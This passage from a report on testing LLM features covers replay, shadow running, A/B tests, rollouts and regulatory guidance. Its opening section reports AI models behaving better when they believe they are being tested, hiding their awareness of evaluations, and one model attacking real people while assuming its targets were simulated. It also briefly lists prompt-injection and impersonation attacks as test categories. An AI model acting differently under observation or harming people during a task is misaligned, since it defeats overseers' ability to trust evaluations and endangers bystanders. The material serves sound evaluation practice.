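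| The model reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Every figure in the table comes from GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't explain the gaps. But GPT-5.2 is much older than the current models, and a newer one might detect differences between replay and real use that GPT-5.2 didn't.

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts a result only if the model acts on that awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), uses the term evaluation invariance for behavior that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. The post quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects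 that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, so readers can't tell how much to discount the audit's results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured such an effect. peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported the same pattern in other experiments, where covert misbehavior became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it.

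Reading what a model writes does not reliably show whether it knows it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified slightly fewer evaluations (72%) but mentioned its suspicion more often (11%). Anthropic likewise says that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested but did not always put it into words. The problem may grow, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

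A model can also wrongly believe that real events are a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior because the model seemed to think nothing was real.

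Test data for a refund assistant may be easy to recognize, for example if a customer is named Test User and has order number 0001. The shop can check by mixing 100 test transcripts with 100 real ones and asking a model to sort them. If the model sorts nearly all of them correctly, the shop should find out which details identified the tests. Williams and colleagues found that the clues were mostly in the format, such as questions worded like an exam.

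### Shadow running

In shadow running, the feature receives each live message and writes a reply that the customer never sees. An employee or the current version of the assistant answers the customer. The shop learns how the new version handles this week's messages with the real order system, including its delays and errors, without having to reconstruct old orders.

The shadow version must be able to read orders but not change them, or a customer could receive two refunds. Because customers don't know that this second system processes their messages, the shop should first check that its privacy notice allows it. The shop also has to pay for two replies to every message.

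Suppose the assistant shadows the support staff for 1,000 messages and makes the same decision as the employee on 940. A manager reviews the other 60 without knowing who made which decision. She finds that the assistant was wrong in 35, the employee was wrong in 15, and either decision was acceptable in 10. Without that review, the shop would have counted all 60 as the assistant's errors. She should also review a sample of the 940, since the assistant and the employee may have misread the same rule.

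Shadow running has the same main weakness as replay. After the first reply, the customer answers the employee, so the assistant is always joining a conversation the employee has shaped. Shadow running is also slower, because the shop can replay last January's messages about engraved gifts in an afternoon but would have to wait until January to shadow new ones.

### Opt-in trials and A/B tests

An opt-in trial is the first of these methods in which customers read and respond to the assistant's replies. The shop might add a button that says "Try our new assistant", with an easy way to reach an employee. Volunteers know the feature is new, so they may forgive its mistakes and describe them in useful detail.

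Customers who volunteer for a trial are not typical, though. Suppose the assistant solves the problem for 90% of volunteers but only 78% of other customers. If one customer in ten volunteers, the rate after a full release will be about 79%, not the 90% measured in the trial. A larger trial won't correct this, because it will contain more of the same kind of people.

An A/B test removes that bias by assigning customers to the old or new version at random. The shop should keep each customer on the same version throughout the test. It should also measure more than whether people like the replies, since relying on that was the weakness of the GPT-4o test. A better measure is how many customers write again about the same problem within two weeks.

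If 10% of customers now write again within two weeks, a test needs about 3,800 customers per version, split evenly, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. A shop with 10,000 customers a month could enroll that many in a little over three weeks, then wait two more weeks to see whether the last ones write again. If only 10% of customers get the new version, about 2,300 people need to use it, and enrolling them takes ten weeks. The smaller share exposes fewer people, but a harmful version stays in use for much longer before the test detects the harm.

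People in an A/B test have not agreed to take the risk, so only a version that has passed the release gate should be tested on them. The test can also miss harms that depend on how many people have the feature. If a customer discovers during a small test that the assistant gives refunds to anyone who claims to be a lawyer, it costs the shop one refund. After a full release, the customer may post the trick online and thousands of people may try it.

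### Gradual rollout

In a gradual rollout, the team gives the new version to a growing share of customers and stops if something goes wrong. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from faults that every earlier method missed. How well it works depends on the number of customers. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 1,000, and the shop has 2,500 conversations a week:

| Stage | Conversations with the new version | Chance that the fault occurs at least once |
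|---|---|---|
| 1% of customers for one week | 25 | 2% |
| 10% for two weeks | 500 | 39% |
| 50% for two weeks | 2,500 | 92% |

A 1% stage at ChatGPT would have reached 5 million of its 500 million weekly users, enough to reveal a very rare fault within hours. At the shop, it would reveal only an obviously broken version. A small company that copies a large one's percentages will therefore learn almost nothing from the early stages of its release. The shop would do better to start at 10% and have an employee read every conversation, about 36 a day.

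Someone also has to notice the fault when it occurs. The shop should decide in advance what will stop the rollout, such as a single unapproved refund above $100 or twice the usual number of complaints, and who can stop it, including at weekends. It should keep the old version running for the remaining customers so it can compare the two over the same days. Otherwise, a rise in complaints after a snowstorm might look like a fault in the assistant.

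Going back to the old prompt takes minutes, but it doesn't recover money already paid out. During the rollout, the payment code can therefore also cap how much the assistant pays out each day. If refunds at the 10% stage normally come to about $800 a day, a cap of $1,500 will rarely delay an honest customer, and a fault nobody notices over a weekend will cost the shop at most $3,000.

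## What do standards and regulated industries ask for?

The shop can decide how much evidence it needs before it releases the refund assistant, but a company that sells software to hospitals often can't, because regulators expect records of what it tested, the requirements it tested against, and the results. Most guidance specific to testing language models is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. Binding duties apply mainly to products that could injure people or affect their rights.

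### Three guidance documents from 2026

Two of the drafts that NIST published in 2026 offer broad guidance on evaluating AI systems. AI 800-2, announced in January in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers automated benchmarks. AI 200-2, introduced in August in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a more general method. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Between those two announcements, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

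| Document | Status | What it asks an evaluator to do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of January 30; comments closed March 31 | Define objectives and choose benchmarks, run them, then analyze and report the results | Methods other than automated benchmarks |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft of August 7; comments closed October 6 | Design an assessment around the organization's own objectives | A standard list of tests |
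| The network's best practice | Completed in July | Choose existing automated tests, set them up, run them and debug them | Writing new tests, interpreting results, attacks on safeguards, and problems specific to agents |

In early December 2026, NIST's news list for the center responsible for AI 800-2 showed no final version.

### Automated benchmarks

NIST wrote the draft AI 800-2 for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. It says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but are especially useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money. Its practices include recording the settings of each test, reporting uncertainty and limiting claims to what the results support. It also suggests releasing transcripts, which it describes as an emerging practice.

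Princeton University researchers objected that the draft concentrates on what a model can do, with too little on how reliably it does it. They wanted reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as average results. Suppose two versions of the refund assistant each fail 20 of 1,000 tasks, so both score 98%. If one version's failures are all badly formatted replies and the other's include five unapproved refunds, only the first would be fit to release.

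The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tried the draft practices on language models that recommend homes to buyers. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organizations signed, reports that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, when evaluators chose what to measure. A well-run evaluation could miss racial steering, which means directing buyers toward or away from neighborhoods because of their race, if nobody had set out to test for it. Manual checks also found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. NFHA therefore asks for human review, deliberate attacks on the models and field testing in high-stakes uses such as housing and healthcare.

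The network's document is more specific than NIST's about setting up a test. It recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final result. With 200 tasks, the shop would have 40 to 60 for the final result, and the margin of error on an 80% pass rate would be 10 to 12 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. A small team should probably choose the size of the final set first and use the rest to adjust its prompts.

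The network also warns that automating grading can push evaluators toward qualities that are easy to score automatically. It advises checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. This is good advice for the shop, but the document as a whole is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It omits two of the shop's hardest problems, which are writing its own tests and testing an assistant that is an agent.

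### The four stages of a TEVV-Athlon

AI 200-2 begins with what an organization wants to know. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages, which the shop could apply like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The shop wants to know whether customers get the refunds they are owed while staff keep control of large payments.
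2. **Define and construct.** It chooses measures for both, such as repeat complaints and unapproved refunds, and builds the tests.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the harness and a small customer trial.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results support, and what it didn't test.

NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon. It tests the system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organization wants to measure.

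This method allows for more validation than AI 800-2 does, because its first stage concerns the organization's goals and the evidence need not come from a benchmark. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, reports that the draft recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing. The draft also warns that a measure can stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. In Marks's experience, organizations can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk.

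The same freedom lets a company choose objectives it already meets. A shop that left fairness out of the first stage could complete all four stages without discovering that its assistant treats some customers worse than others.

### Matching tests to risks

A list of risks makes such omissions less likely. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) proposes six risk categories and matches tests to each. The table applies the categories to the refund assistant and to a second invented feature, which summarizes a patient's records for a doctor.

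| Risk | Matching tests | Possible failure at the shop | Possible failure in a clinical summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with answers from experts; comparison with source documents | Gives the wrong return period | Leaves out a penicillin allergy |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests the feature should refuse or redirect | Explains how to rewire a broken lamp | Recommends a new dose |
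| Privacy and security | Fake personal details planted in test data; hostile instructions hidden in documents | Reveals another customer's address | Includes another patient's test results |
| Bias and unfairness | Pairs of inputs that differ only in a trait such as age or ethnicity | Refuses more requests from customers with foreign names | Describes the same pain less seriously for women |
| Instability under change | A frozen regression suite, rerun whenever the model, prompt or documents change | Stops asking for approval after a model update | Starts omitting doses after a model update |
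| Attacks and misuse | Deliberate attempts to break the feature, with successful attacks added to the regression suite | Pays a customer who claims to be a manager | Obeys an instruction hidden in a scanned letter |

Zhou also divides a feature into three layers: the safeguards, the code that builds prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding application. Each test should target the layer most responsible for the risk. For example, if the summary omits an allergy because the search never retrieved the right document, rewriting the model's instructions won't fix the omission.

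Some of the proposed checks are too weak to use alone. Zhou suggests automatically searching replies for signs of refusal and for forbidden words. A summary that says "I cannot give medical advice, but this dose should be doubled" could pass both searches, so a person or a calibrated model judge would need to read the whole reply.

Zhou's proposal to test small changes less thoroughly is also risky. Under it, a new model provider might require every regression test and a round of attacks, while a minor prompt edit would need only selected tests and monitoring. But the line that limited Claude Code's replies was a minor edit by that standard, and only broader tests revealed that it reduced coding quality. A team should classify a change by the behavior it could affect rather than by the number of words edited.

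The framework combines published research with experience from one product, an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. It includes no metrics or thresholds, and nobody has compared teams that use it with teams that don't. It is more useful as a list of risks to consider than as proof that a feature is safe.

### How the evidence grows with the possible harm

Zhou recommends the most extensive testing for behavior with serious consequences. This changes the requirement and the amount of evidence needed for the two features.

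Every statement the shop's assistant makes about policy must have support in the shop's policy document. The same rule would miss the most dangerous error in clinical summaries, because a summary can contain only true statements and still leave out an allergy. Zhou's definition of a factual error includes omitting critical facts that a competent expert would consider necessary. The hospital therefore needs doctors to list the essential facts in each test record, so that the harness can count how many the summary omits.

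The hospital also needs a stricter limit than the shop. If the shop accepts an unsupported policy statement in up to 1% of replies, about 300 independent replies without a failure would support the claim that it meets this limit. Checking them at two minutes each would take an employee 10 hours. If the hospital accepts a dangerous omission in at most one summary in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 summaries without a failure. Checking them at 10 minutes each would take a doctor 500 hours. If one dangerous omission appeared, the hospital would need about 4,700 summaries to make the same claim.

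Even this would not show that doctors make good decisions with the summaries. A doctor may overlook a warning in the ninth line, or stop opening the full record because the summaries are usually right. Zhou recommends treating the model's output as advice and having a person verify it when the consequences are serious. But the doctor may catch very few omissions without rereading the whole record, and the summary saves little time if they have to reread it.

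For high-risk uses, Zhou proposes small evaluations modeled on clinical trials. The feature first runs in shadow mode, where nobody acts on its output. A limited rollout follows, with close monitoring and written rules for stopping. The measures could include errors, time saved, user satisfaction and near misses, which are mistakes that someone catches before they cause harm.

The hospital might give summaries to 20 doctors for four weeks while 20 others work as usual. It could stop the trial if a doctor nearly prescribes a drug because the summary left out an allergy. Forty doctors might be enough to show a large time saving but would probably be too few to measure rare omissions, so the hospital would still need the 3,000 checked summaries.

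The model, prompt and documents may also change during the trial. Zhou cites a proposal to allow updates under the trial's supervision, with continuous monitoring, instead of evaluating one frozen version. That fits the way software companies work, but it makes the results harder to combine. If the hospital changes the model halfway through a four-week trial, it has only two weeks of evidence about each version.

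The trial's main question is how much the summaries improve doctors' work, a quantity that evaluators call uplift. NIST is drafting guidance on measuring it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the first draft, SP 2400-801, until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.)

### Medical devices

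For medical devices, verification and validation are separate legal duties. Since February 2, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration's quality rules for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard with a separate clause for each. Makers must verify that the design meets the requirements they set for it. Before releasing the resulting product to customers, they must also validate that it can meet the requirements for its intended use.

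The maker needs written plans for both verification and validation, with methods and acceptance criteria. Where statistics are appropriate, each plan must also justify the sample size. The maker therefore has to choose the tests and decide what counts as passing before seeing the results.

Whether a clinical summarizer counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. If it is one, its maker might verify that summaries of 3,000 test records include every listed allergy. Even if the summarizer passed, the maker would still have to validate it, perhaps by having doctors use the summaries to treat simulated patients and checking whether their decisions are safe.

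Zhou draws similar lessons from earlier AI devices, most of which analyze images or make structured predictions. Test data should reflect the intended use and stay separate from training data, and the results should cover clinically important outcomes. For example, scoring how closely a summary's wording matches a doctor's would be a poor substitute for counting the important facts the summary leaves out.

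### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act combines verification and validation in one testing duty. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must test, before the system goes on the market, that it performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's requirements. The provider must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. The Act doesn't set these thresholds, so the provider has to justify its own.

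The Act as passed applied this duty to most listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2, 2027, and the second to as late as August 2, 2028. Providers should check the current legal text before relying on either timetable.

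An assistant that refunds broken lamps isn't among the listed high-risk uses, but a clinical summarizer could be high-risk if it is a medical device for which EU law requires an outside assessment.

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have different duties, and the EU has a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. According to the International Network, the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate internal and external validity. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. These evaluations don't cover the prompt, documents and tools that a shop adds to such a model.

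### Can a standard keep up?

Common standards would make results easier to compare. If two vendors each tell the shop that their assistant is "95% accurate", one may be counting correct refunds and the other polite replies. TechNet (2025), a US association of technology executives, asked NIST for a library of precisely defined metrics that organizations could choose from. It also asked for a common scale for rating how severe faults are, like the one security teams use for software vulnerabilities. An unapproved refund might be rated critical and a misspelled name low.

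The main objection is that testing methods change faster than standards do. NIST says it has repeatedly heard that AI standards need to come quickly, stay rigorous, and include input from people who don't usually take part. Each of those demands makes the others harder to meet. NIST's planned standard on AI testing, still an outline in July 2026, won't focus on specific methods.

Research on model judges supports that caution. In 2024, a standard could reasonably have required evaluators to run every comparison in both orders, but newer judges are much less sensitive to order, so the rule would now add work for little benefit. A standard that named particular benchmarks would also become outdated. *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, cites analyses in which about 3% of benchmark questions could be found in public sources, and performance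 fell by 15% without that leak.

Some systems are also harder to write requirements for. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit that AI companies support, argues that general-purpose models have too wide a range of inputs, outputs and risks to specify in advance, unlike a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The forum wants to extend existing international standards with separate guidance for general-purpose models. Its argument is weaker for the refund assistant, which runs on a general-purpose model but has a narrow job.

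Other parts of testing change slowly. The formula for correcting a judge's pass rate dates from 1978, and teams will still need to know which version they tested, on which tasks, and how many trials failed. A standard could specify those records and define common terms while leaving the choice of grader open. TechNet takes a similar position, praising NIST for not prescribing methods.

The harder dispute is over who chooses what to measure. TechNet would let organizations select metrics according to their circumstances, tolerance for risk and legal obligations. The signatories of the NFHA letter ask NIST to explicitly require tests for discrimination, with stricter standards for fields such as housing, lending and healthcare. TechNet's members would have to meet any stricter standard, while the signatories represent people whom a missing test could harm. The signatories have the better argument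 for high-stakes uses, because a company that never tests for discrimination may have no failure to report. A standard can require testing for discrimination and still let evaluators switch to a better method when one appears.
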